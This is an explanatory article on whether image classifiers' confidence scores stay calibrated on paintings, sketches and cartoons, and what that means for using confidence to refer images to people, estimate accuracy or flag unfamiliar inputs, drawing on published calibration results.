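# What artistic-style shift shows about using a model's confidence to oversee it

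## What are confidence and artistic-style shift, and what would an overseer use confidence for?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar", from a fixed list. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, and many were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. With each answer, the classifier also produces a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right.

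If that reading holds, confidence can work as an oversight signal, meaning a quantity that people or software read from a running system to decide when to check, stop or correct it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example, in which a diagnostic network hands control to a doctor when its confidence is low. But confidence may stay high when it should drop. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes classifiers that "fail silently", with high confidence in wrong answers, and treats estimating when a model is in error as an AI safety concern.

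Paintings, sketches and cartoons are a practical test of this. A network trained only on photographs often fails to recognise a drawing of a goldfish, even though a person who knows goldfish only from photographs would recognise it. An overseer needs to know whether the network's confidence drops when it fails.

### From an image to a confidence

The network passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one real number per class, the logit. A larger logit means more support for that class. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

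$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability, $\hat{p} = \max_k p_k$, also called the maximum softmax probability.

Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier picks the first class at 67% confidence. Double the logits to 4, 2 and 0 and the answer stays the same, but confidence rises to 87%. Only the differences between logits count, and the exponential magnifies them, so a modest stretch turns a hesitant answer into a firm one. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all logits by one number fitted on labelled data.)

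Softmax also has no option for "none of these", because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on, whatever the picture shows. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

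$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the answer, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of images, since hardly any two answers share the same confidence to the last decimal. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), takes the accuracy and the mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

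$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Because ECE uses absolute values, an ECE of 0.10 may come from an overconfident classifier or an underconfident one. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy over the whole set, because bins that err in opposite directions cancel in that gap but not in ECE.

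ECE estimates are somewhat uncertain, so a difference of a point or two between the ECEs in two papers deserves little weight. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that the choice of bins can influence the result and that small test sets make it unreliable. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) still describes calibration error as difficult to estimate, and proposes a measure that is easier to estimate. However, that measure never exceeds one standard version of calibration error and can be near zero when that error is large.

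A good confidence score has high ranking quality as well as good calibration. Ranking quality is how well confidence places right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the actual values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) explains that AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

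A classifier can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Suppose two classifiers label the same ten images, and each gets six right.

- Classifier A gives every answer 60% confidence. Its accuracy is 60%, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence gives no hint of which four answers are wrong, and its AUROC is 0.5.
- Classifier B gives its right answers 99% and its wrong answers 95%. Its AUROC is 1, and a threshold at 97% catches every mistake. Its average confidence is 97.4% against an accuracy of 60%, for an ECE of 0.374 with ten equal bins. (Bins narrow enough to separate 95% from 99% would give 0.386, a small case of the binning problem.)

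*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) calls the two properties "fully orthogonal" and builds a similar pair of cases. *Beyond ECE* (2026) uses the flat profile of classifier A and adds that recalibration that preserves the order of the confidences leaves the ranking unchanged. Such recalibration could therefore repair B but could not help A.

Real networks often look more like B. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their digit classifier had 86% confidence on average even in its wrong answers. But its confidence was usually higher when it was right, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97%.

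### New styles and new objects

Style shift is a change in how objects are depicted while the object classes stay the same. It is one kind of covariate shift, which is any change in the inputs that doesn't change the classes. Blur, fog and a different camera also cause covariate shift. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and then given paintings of cats. It contrasts this with semantic shift, where inputs typically come from classes that weren't in the model's training data.

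A change of style leaves the correct answer on the classifier's list of classes, so the classifier should still label a painted cat as a cat. If a photograph shows an object outside the list, any answer the classifier gives is wrong. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, therefore counts restyled or degraded images of known classes, such as a blurry photograph of a dog, as familiar.

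### The test sets

ImageNet's makers told their annotators to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which instead contains 30,000 "renditions" of 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers searched mainly Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami" and "tattoo". Paid annotators picked out the true examples, and graduate students checked the result by hand. The renditions are real artefacts made by people, though "art" is a loose word for some of them, such as toys and plush objects. Some of the images are also photographs, such as those of sculptures.

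ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) by searching Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, restricting the results to black and white, and removing irrelevant images by hand. When a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the set has fewer than 50,000 independent drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues also included ImageNet-Sketch's line drawings in ImageNet-R, after removing mirrored duplicates and some faulty images. Because the two sets overlap, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate collections would be.

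Stylized-ImageNet contains no art in this sense, because its images are filtered photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made it for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), to study whether networks rely on texture or shape. They ran each ImageNet photograph through AdaIN, a style-transfer algorithm that keeps the rough layout of a picture and replaces its surface with that of another. For each photograph, they took the surface from a painting chosen at random from a pool of 79,434. The filtered image keeps the pose, framing and background of the original photograph, and no artist decided how to draw the animal in it.

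*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) classes ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as natural shifts and Stylized-ImageNet as an artificial one, and its accuracy figures show that the difference is real. A large version of CLIP, a vision-language model that learned from images with text and classifies a picture by comparing it with class names, scored 87.7% on ImageNet-R and 35.5% on Stylized-ImageNet. A large EfficientNet, which learned partly from machine-made labels on 300 million extra images, scored lower on ImageNet-R (74.7%) but higher on Stylized-ImageNet (57.0%). A result on Stylized-ImageNet therefore can't stand in for a result on drawings, and the same presumably applies to results about confidence.

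PACS is older and much smaller, with 9,991 images in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. It is named for its four domains, which are photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Li, Yang and colleagues assembled it for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) from three existing collections of photographs and human sketches and from Google Images. The images are real art, but unlike in the ImageNet tests, researchers usually train on three domains and test on the fourth. A network tested on sketches has therefore normally trained on paintings and cartoons too, so good results on PACS do not show how a classifier trained only on photographs would behave.

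DomainNet is far larger than PACS, with about 0.6 million images in 345 classes and six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches and "real" images, which are mostly photographs. In *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) gathered five of the domains through image search engines. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours cleaning the data, keeping an image only if both annotators assigned to it agreed. The quick drawings come from the online game "Quick, Draw!", in which players draw a given object. For calibration tests, Roschewitz and colleagues treat the "real" domain as familiar and the rest as shifted. They also list a shift in class frequency for DomainNet, so its change from photographs to paintings is not purely one of style.

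### Why a 200-class score and a 1,000-class score do not compare

In the same tests, the large CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet's ordinary photographs and 87.7% on ImageNet-R. These scores don't show that the model recognises art better than photographs, because the photographs came from 1,000 classes and the art from 200.

The 200 classes are also an easier selection. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them partly so that mistakes would be egregious, and they wanted to spare annotators from having to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. For ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, they report an error of 7.9% on photographs of those 200 classes and 63.9% on ImageNet-R. Accuracy therefore falls from 92.1% to 36.1%, a drop of 56 points. Geirhos and colleagues report 76.1% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on photographs of all 1,000 classes. Starting from that figure would give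 a drop of only 40 points, which understates the loss of accuracy by more than a quarter.

Confidence has the same problem, but it is harder to see. A tester who runs a 1,000-class network on ImageNet-R has to decide whether to keep the 800 unused logits in the softmax. Removing them shrinks the denominator, which raises the confidence of the top answer if it is among the 200 classes kept. In the three-class example above, with logits 2, 1 and 0, deleting the middle class raises confidence from 67% to 88%, even though the image and the network are unchanged.

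The remedy is to use the same classes and the same softmax for both test sets. For example, in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and scored them on ImageNet-R using only the 35 classes that the two lists share. ImageNet-Sketch does not have this problem because it has the same classes as ImageNet's validation set.

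### Three uses of confidence in oversight

An overseer might use confidence to decide which individual images to refer to a person. In this scheme, called selective classification, the system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and refers the rest. Coverage is the share of images the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those images. This use depends most on ranking quality, so classifier B would work very well for it and classifier A would not work at all.

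Heng and Soh prove that no score can do better than the maximum softmax probability if, for each individual image, confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. A low ECE is a much weaker condition, which Classifier A meets perfectly because its errors balance out over the group. The overseer also picks the threshold in advance, probably on photographs, and it must still work when sketches arrive. If confidence on all sketches falls below the threshold, every sketch goes to a person, no matter how well confidence ranks them.

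An overseer could also use confidence to estimate the system's accuracy on a new batch of unlabelled images, by averaging the confidence over the batch. Ranking doesn't matter for this use, so classifier A gives exactly the right estimate even though it is useless for referral. Average confidence must equal accuracy on the new images, and good calibration on photographs does not guarantee this for sketches. If the overseer only wants an alarm when accuracy drops, it is enough that average confidence drops noticeably whenever accuracy does.

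The remaining use is to flag unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that confidence is lower on things the network never learned. Some evidence supports this. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then tested it on CIFAR-10 images mixed with pictures of scenes from another collection. Confidence separated the two groups with an AUROC of 95%.

With art, however, researchers disagree about what "unfamiliar" should mean. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) sets out the competing definitions. Some earlier work treated every restyled image as unfamiliar. New-class detection treats all of them as familiar, since their classes are on the list. Failure detection treats a restyled image as familiar only if the classifier gets it right. The definitions call for different confidence on the same picture:

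| Image | To detect failures | To detect new classes | To detect any shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a known class, answered correctly | high | high | low |
| Sketch of a known class, answered wrongly | low | high | low |
| Photograph of an object outside the list | low | low | low |

The uses conflict in the middle row, so a single confidence score can't serve them all. A wrongly labelled sketch should have low confidence if the aim is to refer mistakes or notice a fall in accuracy, but high confidence if the aim is to find new kinds of object.

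### An invented example

Suppose a classifier classifies a batch of photographs and then a batch of sketches of the same classes. The figures are made up to illustrate what confidence would provide for each use.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76% | 82% | 6 points |
| Sketches | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Fall | 46 points | 32 points | |

Average confidence works as an alarm here. Its standard error over a batch of 1,000 images is at most 1.6 points, so a fall of 32 points is far too large to be explained by chance. But it is a poor estimate of accuracy, because average confidence on the sketches is 50% and accuracy is only 30%. An overseer who knew that confidence exceeded accuracy by 6 points on photographs and subtracted that excess would estimate 44%, still 14 points too high. The ECE must be at least 0.20 on the sketches, compared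 with at least 0.06 on the photographs.

The averages don show whether confidence can identify which sketches to refer to a person. The classifier might give its right answers 90% confidence and its wrong ones about 33%, which averages to 50% and lets a threshold catch every error. Or it might give every sketch 50%, and then a person would have to look at all of them or none. A detector of new objects would work poorly in either case. With a threshold of 60%, which is reasonable for photographs that average 82%, it would flag most of the sketches in the first case and all of them in the second, even though every sketch shows an object from the list.

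## How far does confidence fall when a photo-trained classifier sees art?

Confidence falls on art, but often by less than accuracy. For a standard ResNet-50, published figures imply that average confidence drops by at least 15 points between ImageNet's photographs and ImageNet-R, while accuracy drops by 40 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on the training recipe. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on art can have calibration errors that differ by a factor of four, and some recent networks are slightly underconfident.

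### The drop that confidence has to match

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy was 56 points lower on renditions than on photographs of the same 200 classes. Such a loss was typical at the time. ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters, fell from 93.2% to 41.3%. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled images hardly helped, and it still scored only 37.2% on renditions. The best ResNet-50 result, 46.8%, came from distorting the training photographs in two different ways.

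A large ResNeXt did far better than the other networks after pretraining on about a billion Instagram images, which raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.5% to 75.8%. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether the styles in ImageNet-R were still new to that network.

To be calibrated, any network in this group except the Instagram one would therefore need an average confidence above 90% on photographs of the 200 classes and below 50% on renditions. This is possible in principle. Suppose a network gives 80% of photographs a confidence of 0.9 and the rest 0.4, and is right exactly that often at each level. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 80%. If it gives 20% of art images 0.9 and the rest 0.4, and is still right that often at each level, both fall to 50% and the network remains perfectly calibrated.

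Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state the general condition. They assume that the same image would have the same correct label in either setting. Accuracy at a confidence level $p$ then stays the same on art if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{photo}}\bigl[P(Y=\hat{Y}\mid X)\,\big|\,\hat{P}=p\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{art}}\bigl[P(Y=\hat{Y}\mid X)\,\big|\,\hat{P}=p\bigr],$$

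where $X$ is the image. In words, the artworks that receive 90% confidence must be as easy for the network, on average, as the photographs that receive 90%. The two sets of images can otherwise look completely different. Calibration fails when the network gives 90% to artworks that it gets right only half the time.

### Calibration error on photographs and on art

An early measurement on ImageNet-R comes from *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a training method that mixes photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures. For an ordinary ResNet-50, root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error rose from 5.6% on photographs to 19.7% on ImageNet-R, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 36.2%. RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root. Large gaps therefore count for more than in ECE, and the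 RMS error is never smaller than ECE when both use the same bins.

In *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, Kim and Kwon (2024) took four networks with pretrained ImageNet weights and measured their ECE on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Dong and colleagues instead trained their own networks and averaged the results over ten runs. They tested three networks on ImageNet-Sketch and three on PACS, and each time they left the tested style out of training.

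The table gives calibration error in percent, before any recalibration. All figures are ECE except those in the first row.

| Network | Source | Training images | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Hendrycks and colleagues | ImageNet | 5.6 (RMS) | 19.7 (RMS) | | | |
| ResNet18 | Kim and Kwon | ImageNet | | 23.0 | | | 21.9 |
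| VGG16 | Kim and Kwon | ImageNet | | 22.9 | | | 22.3 |
| DenseNet201 | Kim and Kwon | ImageNet | | 26.8 | | | 28.1 |
| WideResNet40 | Kim and Kwon | ImageNet | | 28.9 | | | 30.6 |
| ResNet152 | Dong and colleagues | ImageNet | | | | | 64.3 |
| DenseNet161 | Dong and colleagues | ImageNet | | | | | 69.1 |
| ViT-L | Dong and colleagues | ImageNet | | | | | 55.8 |
| ResNet50 | Dong and colleagues | PACS, other three styles | 22.3 | | 33.1 | 25.1 | 23.1 |
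| DenseNet121 | Dong and colleagues | PACS, other three styles | 9.8 | | 23.2 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Wide-Res50 | Dong and colleagues | PACS, other three styles | 16.9 | | 29.9 | 25.4 | 19.2 |

The networks in the PACS rows had trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches, so photographs were an unfamiliar style for them too. Their results on photographs are not a baseline like the 5.6% for ResNet-50.

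Kim and Kwon also tested two of their networks on ImageNet-C, which consists of photographs degraded by blur, noise, frost and other effects. The ECE averaged about 7% across all levels of damage, including none, so the ECE on art was three to four times as high. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers picked because classifiers get them wrong, all four networks had an ECE above 30%, and each network's ECE was higher than on either art set.

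### How far confidence must have fallen

The table contains no average confidences, but it does limit them, because their gap from accuracy can't exceed the ECE or the RMS error.

For the ResNet-50 in *PixMix*, average confidence on photographs must be between 70.5% and 81.7%, within 5.6 points of its 76.1% accuracy. On ImageNet-R, it must be between 16.5% and 55.9%, within 19.7 points of its 36.2% accuracy. Confidence therefore fell by at least 14.6 points. The drop is probably larger when measured from photographs of only the 200 ImageNet-R classes, because those are easier and the model is probably more confident on them.

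These limits show that confidence falls, but they don't show that it falls less than accuracy does, because the lower end of the range for art is well below 36.2%. More direct evidence comes from *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), which found that a ResNet-101's average confidence was higher than its accuracy on both ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-Sketch.

The limits are also specific to one training recipe. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 in eight ways for *PixMix*. Accuracy on ImageNet-R varied little, from 33.5% to 41.5%, but RMS calibration error ranged from 11.0% to 44.6%. The two recipes with the highest calibration error were Mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another and mixes the labels in proportion.

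| Recipe | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6 | 12.0 | 19.7 | 36.2 |
| Mixup | 5.8 | 7.3 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| CutMix | 6.2 | 9.1 | 43.5 | 33.5 |
| Style transfer | 4.2 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 41.5 |
| PixMix | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 39.9 |

(The error columns give RMS calibration error, and all figures are percentages.)

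An overseer who had checked the Mixup network on photographs would have seen nothing unusual. Checking it on degraded photographs would have misled the overseer, because there it was better calibrated than the ordinary network. RMS error doesn't show whether its average confidence on ImageNet-R was very low or as high as 82%, which would mean no fall.

Higher accuracy on art did not guarantee better calibration. Style transfer, which trains the classifier on photographs repainted by an algorithm, gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R, but four of the other training recipes had lower calibration error there. One of those four, Cutout, was less accurate than ordinary training.

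### Overconfident or underconfident?

Kim and Kwon, like Dong and colleagues, report ECE on art but not accuracy, so their results don't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Kim and Kwon's own correction, which aims to lower confidence on inputs that resemble mistakes, cut ECE on ImageNet-R by 11 to 18 points, which hints that their networks had been too confident.

Dong and colleagues report an ECE of 69.1% for DenseNet161 on ImageNet-Sketch, an error so large that it probably reflects overconfidence at nearly every confidence level. Confidence can't go below zero, so groups of answers with too little confidence can't add more to the ECE than the network's overall accuracy. DenseNet161 could therefore be underconfident on average only if it got more than about 35% of the sketches right and gave many of those right answers very low confidence, which would be strange for a network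 trained on photographs. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was at least 69% and its accuracy at most 31%.

But not all classifiers are overconfident on art. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) plotted reliability diagrams, which compare accuracy with confidence bin by bin and so show whether a model is over- or underconfident. They tested a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) and a vision transformer, both trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection and then on ordinary ImageNet. Both scored 85.5% on ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-R, both gave many answers at low confidence and were right more often than that confidence implied. Vishniakov and colleagues describe them as slightly underconfident.

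This is compatible with a general tendency for shifts to raise confidence relative to accuracy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that tendency in every family of networks it tested, though on degraded and difficult photographs, not art. The size of the effect varied between models. Some current models are underconfident on ordinary photographs, so the effect partly offsets their underconfidence and lowers their ECE.

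A low ECE on art does not show that confidence fell as far as accuracy did. For example, a hypothetical network might have 85% accuracy and 75% average confidence on photographs, and 50% for both on art. Its average confidence on art matches its accuracy, but confidence fell by 25 points and accuracy by 35. An overseer who used the fall in confidence to estimate the fall in accuracy would underestimate it by 10 points, even though the ECE on art might be close to zero.

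### Two very different results on the same sketches

On ImageNet-Sketch, Kim and Kwon report an expected calibration error of 28.1% for DenseNet201, and Dong and colleagues report 69.1% for DenseNet161. The results differ by 41 points even though the two networks belong to the same family. That gap is far larger than the standard deviation of 3.6 points across Dong and colleagues' ten runs.

Differences in training are the most likely cause. Kim and Kwon used weights distributed with PyTorch, a software library. Dong and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a standard cross-entropy loss, which rewards probability on the correct class. In *PixMix*, changing the training recipe shifted the calibration error of a single ResNet-50 by more than 30 points, so a 41-point gap between two separately trained networks is plausible.

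Dong and colleagues report an ECE of 1.47% on photographs for ViT-L, a large vision transformer, and 55.8% on sketches. But the 1.47% is for a network they had already calibrated on photographs, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the network was before that. It is also identical, including the standard deviation, to their result for a ViT-L calibrated with the sketches' own labels, and the same match occurs for PACS. One set of figures may have been copied from the other, which makes the 1.47% a doubtful baseline.

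Kim and Kwon's figures are probably the better guide to widely used ImageNet networks, because many people download the same weights. An overseer could not apply the numbers from either set of results to a different network without testing that network.

### Could bins or class subsets explain the errors?

Binning and sample size have little effect on these results. With 15 bins and the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R, chance adds about one point at most to the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated network. Kim and Kwon also repeated their measurements on degraded photographs with a version of ECE that replaces bins with smooth curves. The two versions differed by less than 0.7 points for all 13 networks they compared. They did not report this check for art, but the bins are very unlikely to explain an error of 22% to 31%.

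The choice of classes is a more serious concern for ImageNet-R, because Kim and Kwon don't say whether they kept all 1,000 classes in the softmax where they report these results. This choice might also partly explain the unusual Mixup and CutMix errors, since removing 800 classes raises confidence most when a network spreads its probability over many classes.

ImageNet-Sketch isn't limited to a subset of ImageNet's classes, and each of Kim and Kwon's four networks had an ECE there within two points of its ECE on ImageNet-R, so the class subset can't be the main reason for the high calibration errors on art. Overconfidence on photographs of ImageNet-R's easier classes can't be large either. A ResNet-50 classified 92.1% of those photographs correctly, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 7.9 points.

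Differences between the pictures other than style may still account for some of the loss of accuracy and calibration. Wang and colleagues collected their sketches independently of ImageNet's photographs, so a sketch of a dog may also differ from the photographs in pose and framing.

### Paintings, cartoons and sketches

On PACS, paintings gave the highest ECE for two of the three networks, at 33.1% for ResNet50 and 29.9% for Wide-Res50. Sketches gave the lowest ECE of the three art styles for both networks, even though they lack the colour and surface detail of photographs. For DenseNet121, paintings and sketches were nearly level and cartoons were lowest.

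The higher ECE on paintings is weak evidence that paintings are especially bad for confidence. Each style was tested on a different network, trained on the other three styles. The network tested on paintings was trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches, while the one tested on sketches was trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons. The higher ECE could therefore reflect the training images as much as the test images. Without accuracies, it also isn't clear whether confidence stayed higher on paintings or the network made more mistakes.

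PACS is also small, with about 2,500 images per style on average, so with 15 bins chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated network an ECE of up to about 4 points. The 8-point difference between paintings and cartoons for ResNet50 is probably real, but the 4.5-point difference for Wide-Res50 is less certain.

In PACS, networks trained only on paintings, cartoons and sketches had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.8% to 22.3% on photographs. Each architecture had a lower ECE on photographs than on any of the art styles. Some miscalibration therefore appears even when the new style is photography, though art seems to add more.

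## Are newer and web-trained models better calibrated on art?

Vision-language models trained on web images are much better calibrated on art than ImageNet classifiers, but many need temperature scaling first. Their training data includes millions of drawings and paintings, so art is not really a new style for them. The evidence that newer ImageNet classifiers are better calibrated on art is weaker, because most of it comes from photographs. A network that is underconfident on ordinary photographs can also have a low calibration error under shift even if its confidence hardly changes.

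### The best-calibrated networks of 2021

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, even as they made fewer mistakes. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested whether this was still true of 180 models from 16 families. Two families that use no convolutions were among the best calibrated: the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, which is built from fully connected layers. When photographs were degraded by blur, noise and similar effects, calibration error grew more slowly for these two families than for the others. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean photographs, but better calibrated on badly degraded ones.

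The amount of training data did not explain the differences. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More images made the networks more accurate, but after temperature scaling the ECE of one small BiT model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. They suspected that architecture mattered more. They tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the comparison doesn't show how extra training images affect calibration on art.

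They did test their main model families on ImageNet-R, using only the logits of its 200 classes, but published the results only as plots. The ECE axis extends to 0.14 for ImageNet-V2 (a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's), 0.3 for ImageNet-R and 0.6 for the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, so calibration on art was probably worse than on ImageNet-V2 and better than on ImageNet-A. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated on all three sets. The models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were also unbeaten in this sense on the other sets.

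This trend across families is encouraging, but an overseer could still end up with a badly calibrated model if its training recipe is bad. In *PixMix*, two recipes gave a ResNet-50 calibration errors above 40% on ImageNet-R. Small differences between the best families mean little, because Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins. With that many bins and 30,000 images, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about two points.

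Minderer and colleagues also asked whether an overseer should prefer the more accurate model or the better calibrated one. They assigned a fixed penalty to referring an image to a person and a larger penalty to a wrong answer. One BiT model had an error rate 8 points lower than another, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty as long as the system referred no more than about 70% of images. This result favours accuracy when the difference in calibration is tiny, but it is weak evidence about how to choose between two networks whose calibration errors on art differ by 30 points.

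### Newer networks with too little confidence

By 2025 the pattern on photographs had changed. *Beyond Overconfidence* compared three current networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, a ViT and the Swin Transformer). The current networks were more accurate on ImageNet but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt's average confidence must therefore have been close to 77%, about 9 points below its accuracy.

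Under shift, calibration improved for the current networks and worsened for the older ones. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the current networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-C, whose images are degraded in 19 ways at five levels of severity, accuracy fell for every network as severity increased, but ECE again rose for the older networks and fell for the current ones.

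A falling ECE looks like an improvement, but simple arithmetic can produce it. Suppose a network's average confidence is $u$ points below its accuracy on photographs. Under a shift, accuracy falls by $a$ points and confidence by $c$ points. The new gap between accuracy and confidence is

$$u - (a - c).$$

The difference $a - c$ is the lag, the part of the accuracy loss not matched by a drop in confidence. If the lag is positive but smaller than $2u$, the gap shrinks after the shift. ConvNeXt's $u$ is about 9.4 points, so its gap would shrink for any positive lag below about 18.8 points.

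The table starts from ConvNeXt's accuracy and approximate confidence on photographs. The two shifts are invented.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 86.2% | 76.8% | 9.4 points too low |
| Mild shift, confidence does not move | 76.8% | 76.8% | none |
| Severe shift, confidence falls half as far as accuracy | 46.2% | 56.8% | 10.6 points too high |

In the mild shift, the gap between confidence and accuracy disappears, but an overseer watching average confidence would see no change. In the severe shift, the gap is about as large as it was on photographs, so calibration looks stable even though the network has gone from underconfident to overconfident. Accuracy can realistically fall by 40 points on art, and an initial underconfidence of 9 points would offset less than a quarter of that loss.

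The same arithmetic makes the two generations look more alike on ImageNet-V2. If the older networks were overconfident at every confidence level, their lag equals the rise in their ECE, which was 1.6 to 5.1 points. If the current networks were underconfident at every level before the shift, their lag was at least the fall in their ECE, which was 2.2 to 3.7 points. So there is no clear sign on this mild shift that confidence followed accuracy better in the current networks, and their lower ECE could come entirely from their calibration before the shift.

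ConvNeXt's result on ImageNet-A is better evidence that its confidence really responds to harder images. ImageNet-A is so difficult that every network's accuracy dropped substantially, but ConvNeXt remained underconfident and its ECE fell slightly, so its confidence must have fallen almost as far as its accuracy.

*Beyond Overconfidence* included no art. ConvNeXt's underconfidence may extend to art, since the ConvNeXt that Vishniakov and colleagues tested was also underconfident on ImageNet-R, but that is only one test set.

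### Recalibration removes the cushion

Temperature scaling works well for the current networks on photographs. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. Isotonic regression and spline calibration, which are more flexible, did even better on ordinary ImageNet.

Recalibration could make calibration worse under strong shifts, though. At the two highest levels of degradation on ImageNet-C, temperature scaling left EVA's ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no correction. All the tested methods also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2. They improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 and the ViT improved on both datasets, and Swin hardly changed on either.

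The likely reason is that recalibration raises an underconfident network's confidence until it matches accuracy on photographs. This removes the initial gap $u$, so any lag under a shift makes the network overconfident. The current networks still had lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration, including under severe shifts.

The researchers also fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT to classify breast ultrasound images, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with between 780 and 109,309 images per task. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on every task, which is nearly the opposite of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet. Recalibration helped a lot on skin lesions but less on the other three tasks. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods.

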